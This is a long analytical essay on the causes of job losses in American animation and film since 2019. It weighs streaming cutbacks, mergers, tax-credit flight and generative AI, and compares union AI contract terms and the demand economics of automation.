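The streaming boom ended first. American companies made 260 streaming series in 2019, 539 in 2022 and 414 in 2025. Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026), a study of creative work in California, explains that subscriptions did not cover the cost of all these series, so companies cut their budgets. Animation orders may have started to fall earlier. UCSD Macro Lab's *Debt, Divestment, and Déjà Vu*, a briefing that opposes the merger of Paramount and Warner Bros., says that approvals of new animated projects have declined since 2021.

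Mergers overlapped with the end of the boom. In 2021, Disney shut Blue Sky, an animation studio it had acquired as part of Fox. Warner Bros. merged with Discovery in 2022, took on about $50 billion of debt, and cut 26 per cent of its television group's staff. Paramount laid off more than 2,000 people after merging with Skydance in 2025. The combined company has since bought Warner Bros. Discovery. It now has nearly $87 billion of debt and wants to save $6 billion a year, according to Lang (2026), in *Skydance Could Cut Half Of Warner Bros. Jobs*. An analysis for Los Angeles County identified about 2,495 local jobs that the two companies might duplicate, but warned against reading this as a forecast of layoffs.

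Subcontracting is much older, but tax incentives have encouraged more of it. Canada introduced a film tax credit in 1995, and about 30 American states now have one that covers animation. California's credit did not cover animation until July 2025. Disney opened a studio in Vancouver in 2021 and made most of *Moana 2* there. CVL estimates that California lost 817 jobs as a result. Cartoon Brew says 338 of these would have been on the production itself and the rest in other industries. Studios are also sending away work that they used to keep in Los Angeles. On the series *Krapopolis*, Bento Box moved background painting and colour design to Ireland and animation to Australia, and laid off several union members.

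Image generators were already available in 2022, but when TheWrap reported the Guild's estimate in 2024, it wrote that generative AI was not yet widely used in animation. If that is right, AI can't explain most of those layoffs.

Some jobs have also disappeared because studios gave one person the duties of several, which Guild members described to TheWrap as "job creep". Nora Meek, a writer and storyboard artist, said studios now expect storyboards so precise that they no longer need a layout artist. Managers had begun to merge these jobs without software, so a researcher who found fewer layout artists in 2026 could wrongly blame automation.

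The causes also act together. Suppose a studio with heavy debts dismisses a colour designer and has software do most of her work. The studio might have kept her if it had not been in debt, or if the software had not been available. Both caused the loss of her job, and there is no correct way to say what percentage of the loss was due to each.

### Evidence that could separate the causes

A fall in jobs while AI use is rising does not show that AI caused the fall. People Matters' *Layoffs hit Hollywood* reports that film and sound employment in Los Angeles County fell by 6,700 in the year to May 2026 "as AI reshapes production". The job figures come from the state, but the evidence about AI comes from a cryptocurrency news site, which reported filmmakers' claims that the tools cut their animation costs by up to 90 per cent. People who don't oppose AI also stretch figures in this way. The UCSD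 briefing attributes the Guild's 2024 layoffs to restructuring after mergers, though TheWrap's article describes several causes.

The timing of the losses is better evidence of AI's role. More than half of the net job loss in the federal data had happened by January 2023, when few studios could have replaced anyone with an AI program that was only months old. AI is therefore a plausible cause mainly for the 47,600 jobs lost after February 2024.

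If AI caused those later losses, studios should be making about as much as before with fewer people, whereas a fall in demand should reduce output and jobs together. TheWrap's *Scripted Los Angeles Film and TV Production Dropped 14% in 2024* reports that the number of scripted productions shot in Los Angeles County fell from 228 in 2022 to 157 in 2024, a fall of 31 per cent. That is close to the county's 36 per cent loss of jobs from the peak to 2025. Nationally, the number of streaming series fell by 23 per cent from 2022 to 2025, while average employment in film and video production fell by 31 per cent. AI could explain some of that gap, but shorter seasons, fewer cinema films or more work abroad could also explain it.

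Output per hour in film and sound recording rose by 21 per cent in 2023 and by almost 7 per cent in 2024, according to a federal series. The 2023 rise is weak evidence of automation, because strikes stopped much of the production work that year while cinemas and distributors, which the series includes, went on earning money from films that crews had already finished.

Comparing regions gives the clearest evidence against AI as the main cause up to 2024. Artists in Vancouver had the same tools as artists in Burbank, yet over five years animation employment in British Columbia grew by 72 per cent. The number of film and television animation projects commissioned worldwide rose from 558 to 860 in the same period. The county analysis attributes more than three-quarters of the decline in film production in Los Angeles to lost market share. The county's share of American streaming series fell from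 34.6 per cent in 2019 to 23.6 per cent in 2025. At its 2019 share, it would have made about 143 series in 2025 instead of about 98.

CVL Economics worked on both the county analysis and the Guild's report, and it has argued for production tax credits before, so it is not a neutral source on how much damage other places' incentives have done. The regional pattern may also have changed since 2024. Luminate (2026) reports that many production centres outside Los Angeles are struggling too. Either weak demand or AI could explain a worldwide slump.

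Another way to judge AI's effect is to compare job losses among people whose work AI can do with losses among people whose work it can't. Generative tools threaten a colour designer more directly than a carpenter or a driver on a film set. Yet animation employment in California fell by less between 2019 and 2024 than film and video employment across the country. Location shooting in Los Angeles was still declining in the autumn of 2026, according to *On-Location Filming in LA Drops 4.8%* (2026). The comparison would be more convincing within one studio, between the artists who colour drawings and those who direct, or between beginners and veterans. Even then, a shortage of jobs for beginners could have other causes. The UCSD briefing estimates that about 7,000 students a year earn American degrees in digital arts and animation, for at most 6,000 openings, so some graduates would fail to find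 work even if no studio used AI.

### The Otis College study

Patrick Adler and Taner Osman used several of these tests together in their research for Otis College, an art school in Los Angeles. They found that California lost about 114,000 creative jobs between late 2022 and 2025, from a peak of 848,000. Employment in film, television and sound fell by 29.6 per cent. That sector has 19 per cent of the state's creative jobs, so it must account for roughly half of the loss.

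The study divides the loss using *shift-share analysis*, which compares a region with the country. Suppose a state begins with 1,000 film jobs and loses 180. If all employment in the country grew by 2 per cent, growth at that rate would have added 20 film jobs in the state. If film jobs nationwide fell by 10 per cent, film did 12 points worse than the whole economy, which accounts for a loss of 120. Together, these give a net loss of 100 jobs. The state lost the other 80 because its film industry did worse than film nationwide. For California's creative economy, the study attributes 57,000 lost jobs, half of the total, to this regional part and the other half to broader industry trends.

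To look for signs of AI's effect, the researchers used three published measures of how far AI could perform the tasks in each occupation, and tracked employment in the most exposed quarter of creative jobs. It had grown faster than employment in the rest of the state's economy. Writers, software developers and artists gained jobs after ChatGPT appeared, while actors and dancers lost them. The industries where California had fallen furthest behind the country were not the ones most exposed to AI. The researchers conclude that "AI is not responsible" for the recent losses, which they attribute to high costs in California and restructuring in several industries.

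None of the more than 20 people interviewed in effects, animation, editing and software described AI as replacing a whole role. The owner of an effects company said that one television production had 15 artists correcting AI output, and that their wages cancelled out the savings. Forty-three per cent of film and sound companies use AI, compared with about 20 per cent of all American businesses, but several studios said they used it mainly for office work such as billing and email.

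The study is good evidence that AI had not caused mass unemployment among creative workers by 2025. Its conclusion that AI was not responsible at all is too strong, partly because shift-share analysis shows where jobs disappeared but not why. If AI had eliminated 50 of the 1,000 film jobs in the example, and the same proportion in every other state, those 50 would appear as an industry trend. Only the exposure measures could reveal them, and these fit animation poorly. One covers exposure to large language models, which work mainly with text, and another dates from 2021, before the current image and video generators. The most exposed quarter also combines artists with writers and programmers, so growth in some of these occupations could hide losses among in-betweeners or concept artists.

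The study lists the sectors with the largest California-specific losses, and none lost more than 4,500 jobs. There are only nine sectors, so their losses cannot add up to 57,000. The list may leave out film, which would be an important omission. The method section also says that the occupational data are national, although the main text presents them as evidence about California.

The study counts jobs using unemployment insurance records, which generally omit the self-employed, and freelancers are the easiest people to stop hiring. According to a companion report from Otis College (2026), the number of core creative workers in the state has kept growing even as creative jobs have fallen. This is reassuring if those workers are employed on good terms, but they may include laid-off artists who now do occasional freelance work.

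The interviews probably understate AI's effect too, because the researchers spoke to people who still worked in these fields, some of whom hid their use of AI. One video editor kept quiet about it for fear of seeming "expendable". Another said there was no longer a budget for an assistant editor, but there was a lot of talk about "these great tools that you could use". This strongly suggests that the assistant's job was lost to AI, or at least to a manager's belief that AI could do it.

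### A forecast for 2026

CVL Economics had expected a much larger effect. After surveying 300 entertainment executives in late 2023, it projected that generative AI would affect 21.4 per cent of American film, television and animation jobs by 2026, or about 118,500. TheWrap reported an estimate that AI could "disrupt" at least 29 per cent of animation jobs.

AI can "affect" or "disrupt" a job by taking it over completely, by making it possible to merge it with another, or by changing some of its tasks. The projected total combines these outcomes, so it is not a count of eliminated jobs, and whether the forecast came true depends on which outcomes count.

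If CVL's forecast meant that AI would eliminate 118,500 jobs, it was almost certainly wrong. Film and video production lost 42,600 jobs from all causes between December 2023 and February 2026. The comparison is not exact, because CVL's numbers imply a workforce of about 554,000, more than twice the size of the federal category. The 42,600 jobs were 19 per cent of the December 2023 total, which is close to CVL's forecast in percentage terms, but they include jobs lost to debt, weak demand and foreign studios.

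The forecast may well have come true if a job counts as affected whenever AI changes part of it. With 43 per cent of film and sound companies using AI for something, it would not be surprising if one job in five had changed. But we could not tell from that how many people were out of work. The forecast also relied on the expectations of executives, many of whom had only just begun to try the tools. TheWrap reports that 78 per cent of the companies involved in animation had adopted generative AI or planned to, so the figure includes firms that were not yet using it.

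### Marvel and the other layoffs of 2026

By 2026 AI tools were good enough that they could no longer be ruled out as a cause of job cuts on timing alone. Disney, under its new chief executive Josh D'Amaro, announced about 1,000 job cuts in April. Pixar was reportedly among the divisions hit hardest in another round in July (Lang, 2026, *Pixar Hit By Disney Layoffs Amid ‘Long And Lean’ Production Shift*). By November Disney had reportedly asked managers to cut annual costs by 20 per cent, partly through redundancies (Lang, 2026, *Disney’s Year Of Cuts Continues, Thousands More Layoffs Incoming*).

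Netflix cut about 1,000 jobs in October, or 6 per cent of its workforce. Financial trouble is a poor explanation, because the company had made $11 billion in profit the year before. Most of the cuts were in the product, technology, legal and personnel departments. *Netflix Layoffs Hit Animation As Streamer Cuts 1,000 Jobs* (Lang, 2026) names two animation managers who left, but it was unclear whether any artists had lost their jobs.

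The loudest argument about AI concerned a much smaller group, the visual development team at Marvel Studios. The team designs characters, costumes and settings, mainly for live-action films, and its work is similar to that of concept artists in animation. The Week's *Disney lays off nearly the entire Visual Development team at Marvel Studios* (2026) reported that the April cuts eliminated almost the whole team. Gizmodo's *Marvel Studios’ Former Art Staff Discuss ‘Shortsighted’ Layoffs* reported that the team had 13 to 15 people before the cuts and "just a handful" afterwards, which suggests a loss of about ten jobs.

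Even that is disputed. In Popverse's *Marvel layoffs hit around 7% of staff, impacting movies, TV, and comics* (2026), sources inside Marvel said that the department was not down to a skeleton crew and that Marvel had no plan to send all its future design work to freelancers. Popverse estimated that Marvel as a whole had lost fewer than 50 people.

D'Amaro wrote in a memo to staff that Disney needed a "more agile and technologically-enabled workforce". Many readers took this to mean AI, though he did not say that AI had replaced anyone. Kotaku quotes a post that called it "AI talk without them actually just saying it". Evangeline Lilly, an actress in several Marvel films, accused Disney of turning its back on the artists who had built its power, according to ScreenCrush.

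The claim grew as it spread. The OECD's *Disney Replaces Marvel Artists with AI, Leading to Mass Layoffs and Outcry*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, states as fact that Disney replaced the team with AI systems trained on the artists' earlier work. It also says Disney laid off about 8 per cent of its workforce, although the reports gave that figure for Marvel alone. The OECD warns readers not to treat such entries as its official view.

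Forbes, which broke the story, had reported that the layoffs did not appear to be connected with AI. Its explanation, as summarised in Cosmic Book News' *Doomsday*, was that Disney wanted to save money, Marvel was making fewer films and series, and some of the artists would return as contractors on particular projects. Tom Bancroft, a former Disney animator, gave Kinchlow a similar account after talking to artists. He thought AI was "part of it" but that most studios no longer wanted permanent staff. He also mentioned rumours that Disney was training its own models on its films.

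Disney's silence about AI is weak evidence of whether it has replaced artists with software. A studio would have good reason not to tell its fans or the unions about such a change, but it might also avoid denying one so that investors think it is ahead. The smaller number of films is easier to verify, since *Avengers: Doomsday* is Marvel's only cinema release of 2026.

If contractors design the next films much as the staff did, these artists will have lost secure jobs without any task loss, as Ruth did when her studio sent the tracing abroad. If a few artists with image generators do the work of a dozen, AI will have been part of the reason they lost their jobs. The credits of later Marvel films may help show which happened, though they won't show how many weeks each artist worked. *Doomsday* won't help much, because the team had probably finished most of its designs before April.

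## Bargaining over AI in animation

A union contract can set rules for how an employer introduces a new tool and what the employer owes the people affected. It could not have prevented most of the layoffs since 2022, because it can't pay off a studio's debts or revive a cancelled series. American entertainment unions have negotiated several sets of AI rules since 2023, and the Animation Guild's are weaker than those for writers and voice actors. Under the Guild's 2024 agreement, a studio must tell artists before it requires them to use generative AI and must discuss the requirement if they ask, but the studio makes the final decision.

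### What a union can ask for

Suppose Ruth, the invented tracer, had belonged to a strong union when her studio bought the photocopier. The union could have demanded *control over adoption*, from advance notice to a veto. It could have asked for minimum *staffing levels*, with a set number of tracers on each film however fast the machine was. It could have claimed *the new work*, so that only union members ran the photocopier. It could also have asked for *retraining* for Ruth, and *severance* pay if she had to leave.

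Generative tools make two more demands important. The photocopier worked without using Ruth's old cels, but a developer can train an image model on an artist's drawings, so a union may want the studio to get her *consent* before it uses past work in this way. The union may also want *a share of the gains*, such as a payment each time the studio uses the trained model. Animation artists sought a similar share in 1969, when they asked for residuals from reruns.

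These demands help different people. Staffing minimums protect jobs, including jobs for beginners, while severance helps only someone who has already lost one. Consent and a share of the gains most help artists with a large body of work, and do little for a young in-betweener whom the studio never hires.

### The Guild's AI clauses

The Guild bargains with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the big studios. AI was Guild members' top priority in the 2024 talks, according to *The Animation Guild Releases GenAI Study*. LAist reported that the union also wanted pay equity and limits on subcontracting. Members ratified a three-year deal that December, with 76.1 per cent in favour, according to *The Animation Guild Ratifies New AMPTP Contract*.

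The fullest wording of the AI terms is in a separate contract for Sony Pictures Animation, The Animation Guild's *Memorandum of Agreement of September 24, 2025* (2026). The negotiators probably copied most of its AI article from the 2024 deal, since it matches published summaries of that deal and still mentions the AMPTP in places, but some details may differ.

Under the Sony contract, a studio that wants a storyboard artist to use an image generator must first give her written notice. She can ask for a consultation and suggest another approach, such as drawing the panels herself, but only if the production schedule leaves time. The studio can still require her to use the generator. The contract covers her while she writes prompts or checks the results, and she keeps her usual pay and credit. If someone sues over the images, the studio pays for her defence, provided she followed its policies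 and was not grossly negligent.

The contract lets the union ask the studio twice a year which important AI systems it uses or plans to use, and discuss their effect on jobs, including the hiring of beginners. Up to eight union representatives may attend these meetings, and they must sign confidentiality agreements. A joint committee is supposed to design training in AI tools and in skills for other jobs. The clause on paying for the training contains only the bracketed note "Discussion of funding mechanism".

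An arbitrator can award money if the studio breaks these rules but cannot prohibit or restrict an AI system. A studio that failed to give notice might therefore have to compensate the artist but could keep using the system.

A much older clause on "technological change," which refers to a 1965 agreement among Hollywood unions, deals with people who lose their jobs. The employer has an "unrestricted right" to introduce new equipment, but if the equipment permanently displaces someone with enough service, the employer has to try to retrain that person for an available job or provide displacement pay. Someone with ten years' service gets five weeks' pay, or about $12,500 at Sony's current minimum of $62.58 an hour for a senior animator.

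Few artists are likely to receive that much. A year counts only if the artist worked at least 200 days for the same employer, so a nine-month job, with about 195 working days, falls short. The artist also has to show that technology caused the loss, which is difficult when studios hire people for one production and let them go at the end. The clause exempts experiments, so a studio could call a new video model experimental for as long as its developers were still supervising its use.

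### What the Guild failed to win

Under the 2024 agreement, artists cannot refuse to use AI, and studios can train models on their work. This training matters because studios can use it for *fine-tuning*, giving an existing model extra training on a smaller set of pictures, such as every drawing of the girl, so that its output matches them. The Guild proposed restrictions on this but did not get them, according to Variety VIP+'s *Why Studios Training AI on Artist Work Has Risks*. Sam Tung, a storyboard artist on the negotiating committee, said members feared that drawing designs that improve a studio's model was "effectively digging your own grave."

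The Sony contract protects an artist's prompts better than her drawings. The studio may not require her to hand over prompts in a way that causes a colleague to lose a job. But the contract does not forbid fine-tuning a model on her drawings, which could have the same effect.

The Guild also failed to get minimum crew sizes for artists. It won a minimum of three writers on animated television shows, but *3 Animation Guild Leaders to Vote Against New Contract* reports that a studio can avoid the minimum by hiring one writer or one team to write the whole show.

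Mike Rianda, who directed *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* and served on the negotiating committee, opposed the deal, writing that studios could replace workers with AI, force them to use it, and "give you AI work to finish on any timeline". Kelly Lynne D'Angelo, also on the committee, argued that a "no" vote could give the union more leverage. She conceded that members might lose other gains, which included a 7 per cent raise in the first year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Animation Guild board defends contract deal as some members critique AI terms* (2024).

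TheWrap's *Animation Guild Executive Board Defends Hollywood Deal Amid Frustrations From Committee Members* quotes the Guild's reply that the producers would never have accepted a ban on generative AI, and that a ban would have sent the work to non-union workers. The history of subcontracting supports this argument. But the argument is weaker against giving individual artists a right to refuse, because if one artist refused to use an image generator, the studio could give the job to a willing colleague. Such a right would work like a ban only if nearly everyone refused.

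### Writers and voice actors

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) won that right in 2023 after a strike. Under its contract, a company cannot force a writer to use AI and must disclose any AI-generated material it gives the writer. AI text also doesn't count as source material. Written By, the union's magazine, explains that a studio therefore can't generate a rough script and pay a writer the lower fee for a rewrite. The writers also won staffing minimums for television.

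The writers' 2026 contract, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030 according to WGA documents, keeps these terms and adds little. WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* says a company must notify the union if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system, and the union can ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. Payment is not guaranteed. Loeb's *Navigating Guild and Union AI Positions* (2026), a law firm's account, describes the rule as covering publicly available systems, so a studio would probably not have to give notice if it trained a private model, the kind Tung worried about, on its own scripts.

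Voice actors have stronger rules about consent. Members of SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, approved new television animation contracts on 29 October 2026, with 94.5 per cent in favour (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*). The contracts run until June 2030 and keep the previous agreement's AI terms for animation. SAG-AFTRA's *Summary of the Tentative 2023 Television Animation Agreement* (2024) says a producer that uses a synthetic voice instead of an actor must notify the union and bargain over it. A producer also needs an actor's consent to use the actor's name in a prompt to create a voice. SAG-AFTRA's *Contract Bulletin A.I. for TV Animation* (2025) adds that the rule on synthetic voices covers all characters, so it would apply to animals as well as humans.

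The new deal also adopts improvements from the union's 2026 live-action contract, according to *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* (Lang, 2026). The live-action terms mostly cover digital replicas, which are computer copies of a performer's voice or appearance. *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (Association of Talent Agents, 2026) lists a minimum fee and residuals for some replicas that performers already have. From July 2027, producers will also need a performer's consent to dub a performance into another language with a replica. During a strike, they can't use a replica for work that the performer could refuse.

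### Apple's effects staff and Blizzard's game workers

Two smaller groups won their first contracts in the autumn of 2026. One was the visual effects staff employed directly by Apple Studios, who had voted 12–0 in August 2024 to join IATSE, the Animation Guild's parent union. They include production managers, coordinators and people who handle data on set. Lang (2026) reports in *Apple Studios VFX Workers Secure First IATSE Union Contract* that their contract adopts the AI terms IATSE had negotiated for film crews. According to *IATSE Agreement Clears the Way to Use Artificial Intelligence as a Tool*, those terms provide for consultation on request and a training committee, and bar employers from outsourcing AI work to non-union labour.

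At Blizzard, the Microsoft-owned maker of *World of Warcraft*, nearly 1,900 workers ratified contracts in September after two years of bargaining. The contracts require the company to discuss, evaluate and bargain over its use of AI in the workplace. Anyone laid off gets four extra weeks of severance and has priority for vacancies for 14 months, according to Lang (2026), in *Nearly 1,900 Blizzard Workers Ratify First Union Contracts*. The extra severance applies whatever caused the layoff, whereas under the Sony contract a worker with one year's service gets one week of displacement pay, and only if technology caused the job loss.

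The table places each contract on the list of demands. A dash means that accounts of the contract mention no such term.

| Demand | Animation Guild (2024; Sony 2025) | Writers (2023 and 2026) | Voice actors (2026) | Apple effects staff (2026) | Blizzard (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over adoption | Notice and consultation | Right to refuse AI tools | Bargaining over synthetic voices | Consultation | Bargaining over AI use |
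| Staffing levels | Television writers only | Television writers' rooms | – | – | – |
| The new work | Contract covers staff who use AI | AI text is not source material | – | No outsourcing of AI work to non-union labour | – |
| Retraining | Committee; some duty to retrain | – | – | Committee | – |
| Severance | 1 to 19 weeks if technology displaces someone | – | – | – | Four extra weeks; recall rights |
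| Consent to use of past work | Not for drawings | Notice of training licences | Consent for prompts with names and many replicas | – | – |
| Share of the gains | – | Talks about licence payments | Pay for some replicas | – | – |

### Why the terms differ

The most useful comparison is between the cartoon writers represented by the Animation Guild and the live-action series writers represented by the WGA. They do similar work, often for the same companies, and language models threaten both. Yet a live-action writer can refuse to use AI, while the Sony contract lets the studio require a cartoon writer to use it. Both groups are about equally easy to replace with AI, so that can't explain the difference. The live-action writers had been on strike for months, whereas the Guild reached its deal without even holding a strike authorisation vote.

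The same explanation fits film crews. TheWrap reports that art directors in another IATSE local asked for contract language like the writers' but got consultation instead. IATSE did not strike in 2024, and 85 per cent of those voting accepted its contracts. IATSE has far more members than the writers' union, so size alone was not enough to win that language.

A union can also benefit from someone else's bargaining. Twelve voters at Apple probably could not have forced one of the world's richest companies to accept AI rules they wrote themselves, but they received terms that already existed. Television voice actors also gained from the live-action contract of a union that had struck over AI. The Ankler reported in August 2024 that SAG-AFTRA's video game performers were on strike and that AI was the only unsettled issue, so producers had good reason to take the union's threats seriously.

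Ownership probably explains what employers will concede on AI better than ease of replacement does. Software can imitate voices well, yet voice actors won strong consent rules. An actor's voice remains her own, so she can refuse to let a studio copy it. A studio normally owns the drawings it pays for, so a character designer can't stop it from training a model on them. Ease of replacement may still matter. The studios gave up little in 2023 by promising not to force AI on writers. Written By says the WGA has met every major studio since then and found no evidence that any was using AI to write scripts. A similar promise to colourists or in-betweeners would be a bigger concession, because software can already do much of their work.

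Public visibility explains less. Famous actors draw attention to a dispute, but writers won the strongest right to refuse AI, even though most viewers couldn't name the writers of their favourite series.

Overseas studios weaken the Guild mainly by making a strike less dangerous to employers, as they did in 1982. Timing also hurt the Guild, which negotiated in 2024 after mass layoffs, when many members could not afford to lose more work. In *The Animation Guild Releases Statement on Contract Ratification*, its board defended the deal as strong "given our leverage". There are too few contracts to say exactly how much each factor contributed, but the comparison between the two groups of writers suggests that a credible strike threat mattered more than the kind of work.

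### The studios' case for flexibility

In 2023 the studios argued that it was too early to bargain over AI and wanted to wait until 2026, according to Fortune (2023). Loeb explains that companies did not yet know how they would use AI. This was a fair point about detailed rules, because a contract written in 2023 that listed particular image generators would have been out of date well before it expired.

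Studios also have trouble separating AI from ordinary software. The Sony contract lets them keep using the non-generative functions of programs such as Photoshop and Maya. But Maya now includes the generative tool MotionMaker, so a broad ban on AI could interfere with a program that animators use all day. If an artist secretly used a generator to design a character, the studio might be unable to claim copyright in it, so employers also need some control over how artists use AI.

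A group convened by the producer Kathleen Kennedy and Susan Ruskin of the American Film Institute has proposed a separate category of AI use called "Human Generative Workflows", in which people keep detailed creative control of the technology (Rushfield, 2026, in *First Look*). A contract could use such a category to treat software that colours an artist's drawings differently from software that generates the whole shot. The category would not settle staffing levels, because three artists with close control of their tools might still replace ten.

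The case for flexibility has limits. According to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), the studios asked in 2026 for a four-year actors' contract instead of the usual three, to make the industry more stable. Fixing terms until 2030 fits poorly with the claim that AI changes too fast for firm rules, though regular meetings leave some room for adjustment. The argument also applies much more to staffing minimums and a right to refuse, which would restrict how a studio uses AI, than to Blizzard's severance and recall rights. Under those rights, the company can adopt any tool it likes and owes the same to everyone it lays off.

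### Katzenberg's advice to artists

On 23 September 2026, Jeffrey Katzenberg published an essay on X arguing that artists are right to worry about AI but should fight over its terms, not the technology itself. Lang (2026) reports in *Katzenberg On AI In Animation, Artist Jobs, And Compensation* that he urged them to negotiate consent, credit and pay. He answered "Certainly not" when an artist he had known for decades asked him whether AI video meant the end of her profession.

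Katzenberg admitted that new technology destroys jobs. He mentioned the artists DreamWorks displaced when it stopped making hand-drawn features, and the cinema musicians who lost work when films gained sound. "Those pit jobs did not come back," he wrote. But he argued that sound had also created new kinds of work, and that cheaper production would lead to more films and bolder ones.

Lang objects that the essay explains little about how those gains would reach people who lose their jobs. This is a serious omission, because none of Katzenberg's three terms is designed to help them. Credit does little for a colourist the studio no longer hires. Payment for training on her old drawings might help, but a single payment would probably not replace a career, and an artist just out of college would have few drawings to license.

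He also says too little about how artists would obtain these terms. The Guild's members already keep their credit when they use AI, but in 2024 they bargained together for limits on training on their work and failed. One artist asking for the same limits in her own contract would usually have less power, unless the studio particularly wanted her. Katzenberg's firm has invested in Cartwheel, which makes AI tools for character animation, so he stands to gain if artists accept the technology. His advice is still sensible for established artists with a distinctive style, who have something a studio may need to buy.

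### The contract that expires in July 2027

The Guild's agreement runs until 31 July 2027, according to GreenSlate's *The Animation Guild Local 839 Increases and Changes*. After the 2024 vote, the Guild's business representative, Steve Kaplan, said members had made clear that generative AI needed more attention. He promised to lobby for legislation and for tax incentives for human-made work, and to file grievances against abuses, according to TheWrap's *Animation Guild Ratifies New Contract With Studios and Streamers*. The most likely starting points for the next talks are the demands that failed: limits on training, a right to refuse AI, staffing minimums for artists and stronger rules on outsourcing.

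The weak job market has affected the Guild's president, Danny Lin, who lost a job as a story artist on a feature in the summer of 2025, shortly before the union's election, and applied for work outside entertainment. In *See You at the Union Hall!* (2026), Lin promises to fight for an industry that "puts the workers first instead of the shareholders".

The Guild has been organising more workers before the talks. Lang reports that in 2026 production managers at Sony Pictures Animation voted to join and remote staff at DreamWorks won their first contract. These gains could make a strike more effective, because a studio would have more trouble continuing a film if the people who schedule it and the artists working from other states also stopped work. But the writers and actors have contracts until 2030, so the Guild probably can't count on them to strike alongside it in 2027.

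Better AI tools could also help keep production going during a strike, as foreign studios did in 1982. Live-action actors have already won some protection against this through their rule on digital replicas. The Sony contract has no equivalent rule to stop a studio from replacing striking animation artists with models trained on their drawings.

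## Whether past recoveries predict another one

Better contract terms can protect people who still have work, but only higher demand can bring back lost jobs. Union membership in Los Angeles has recovered from two deep falls, first in the boom of the 1990s and then over roughly a decade after Disney's 2001 cuts. These recoveries are weak evidence that there will be a third, as optimists about generative AI expect, because rising revenue drove both and cheaper tools contributed little. The more labour AI saves, the more people will have to spend on animation to keep the same number of artists employed.

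### The optimistic argument

Ted Sarandos, co-chief executive of Netflix, made the argument briefly in 2024. According to The A.V. Club's *Netflix's CEO on AI*, he said that animation "didn't get cheaper, it got better" when it moved from drawing to CG, and that more people work in it than ever. The Animation Anomaly's *Here's How AI Is [Eventually] Coming For Your Animation Job* compares AI with the Xerox camera, Disney's CAPS system and CG software, which replaced some workers but not all of them at once, and created new roles. *AI and the creative industries* (Davies, Siddique and colleagues, 2025), a London School of Economics report that Netflix funded, makes the fullest case.

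Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Each new tool reduced the labour needed for a minute of animation.
2. Cheaper production led studios to make more.
3. The extra work needed people.
4. Generative AI is a tool of the same kind.
5. So employment in animation will recover.

Even if the four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. If a tool halves the labour needed per minute of animation and studios respond by making 50 per cent more, the extra minutes do need people, but employment still falls by a quarter. For employment to recover, output must grow enough to offset the labour the tool saves.

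### Did earlier tools make animation cheaper?

Limited animation and the Xerox camera both saved labour. CAPS is harder to classify because Disney used the savings to make visually richer films. Runaway production, which sent work to studios abroad, reduced wage costs but not the amount of labour needed.

Sarandos's remark makes this worse for the optimist. If CG did not make animation cheaper, cheaper production can't have created the jobs that followed.

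Generative tools can add detail without adding much labour. This weakens the best argument for another recovery, which is that better pictures need people too, as Disney's richer colouring did after CAPS. Gerut (2026), in *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary*, reports that 300 Netflix titles had used generative AI by July, mostly in post-production. The uses included crowd scenes and historical battles, and Sarandos said some productions would otherwise have had to scale back key shots. A bigger battle scene used to require more work from effects artists, but it may now require more computing time instead.

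### How much more would studios have to make?

Cheaper production has not always led to more animation. Disney released fewer features in the decade after it adopted the Xerox camera. Television gives more reason for optimism, because Hanna and Barbera could not have made cartoons for it at MGM's prices. However, much of the drawing later went abroad.

The economist James Bessen has a theory of why automation adds jobs in some periods and removes them in others. In *AI and Jobs* (2018), he uses the example of American cotton. Output per worker rose nearly 30-fold during the nineteenth century, but people bought 100 times as much cotton cloth, so the mills needed more workers. By the mid-twentieth century, most people had full closets, as Bessen writes in *Automation and jobs*. Lower prices no longer sold much more cloth, so further automation cut jobs.

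Economists measure this response with the *price elasticity of demand*. At an elasticity of 2, a 1 per cent fall in price raises sales by about 2 per cent. Bessen estimates that the elasticity fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. In his model, labour is the only cost, so automation adds jobs whenever the elasticity is above 1.

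Animation has other costs, such as computers, music and offices, so it needs a higher elasticity. If a minute of animation costs $100, of which $80 is labour, a tool that halves the labour cuts the cost to $60. If prices follow costs and the elasticity is 1.5, buyers want 2.15 times as many minutes. Each minute takes half the labour, so studios employ about 108 people for every 100 they had before.

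In general, let *s* be the share of labour per minute that the tool saves, *t* labour's share of the cost, and *e* the elasticity. Price falls to (1 − *ts*) of its old level, and employment becomes

(1 − *s*)(1 − *ts*)⁻ᵉ

times its old level. The table shows the result when labour is 80 per cent of the cost, which is an assumption chosen for illustration.

| Elasticity | Jobs per 100 after a 50% labour saving | Jobs per 100 after a 90% labour saving |
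|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65 | 19 |
| 1 | 83 | 36 |
| 1.5 | 108 | 67 |
| 2 | 139 | 128 |

Employment stays level if the elasticity is about 1.36 for the 50 per cent saving, or about 1.81 for the 90 per cent saving, which is roughly what Katzenberg forecast.

After a 90 per cent saving, studios have to make ten times as many minutes of animation to employ the same number of people. Each minute costs $28 instead of $100, so buyers have to spend 2.8 times as much as before. After a 50 per cent saving, they have to spend only 20 per cent more than before.

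This helps in judging what Sarandos told investors in July 2026. Gerut reports him saying that the savings from AI "will likely be reinvested into more content". If Netflix kept its budget fixed and spent all the savings on more programmes, its elasticity would be 1, and the formula gives 83 or 36 of every 100 jobs remaining. Netflix also expects to spend 10 per cent more on content this year, though some of the increase is for live programmes. The extra spending would raise the 83 to about 92 but the 36 only to 39.

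The formula leaves out the cost of the tool, which makes its result more optimistic. If a studio spends half its saved wages on computing, the price falls by only half as much, but the tool replaces just as many artists.

### Evidence on demand from China

China has the best recent evidence on how demand for animation responds to lower costs. AI "comic dramas", animated serials made for phones, spread there in 2025 and 2026. Panda Shorts' *100,000 Titles, a Production Frenzy* (2026) reports that AI cut the serials' cost per minute by up to half. On the video platform Kuaishou, monthly output rose by 567 per cent between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, and daily revenue rose by 900 per cent.

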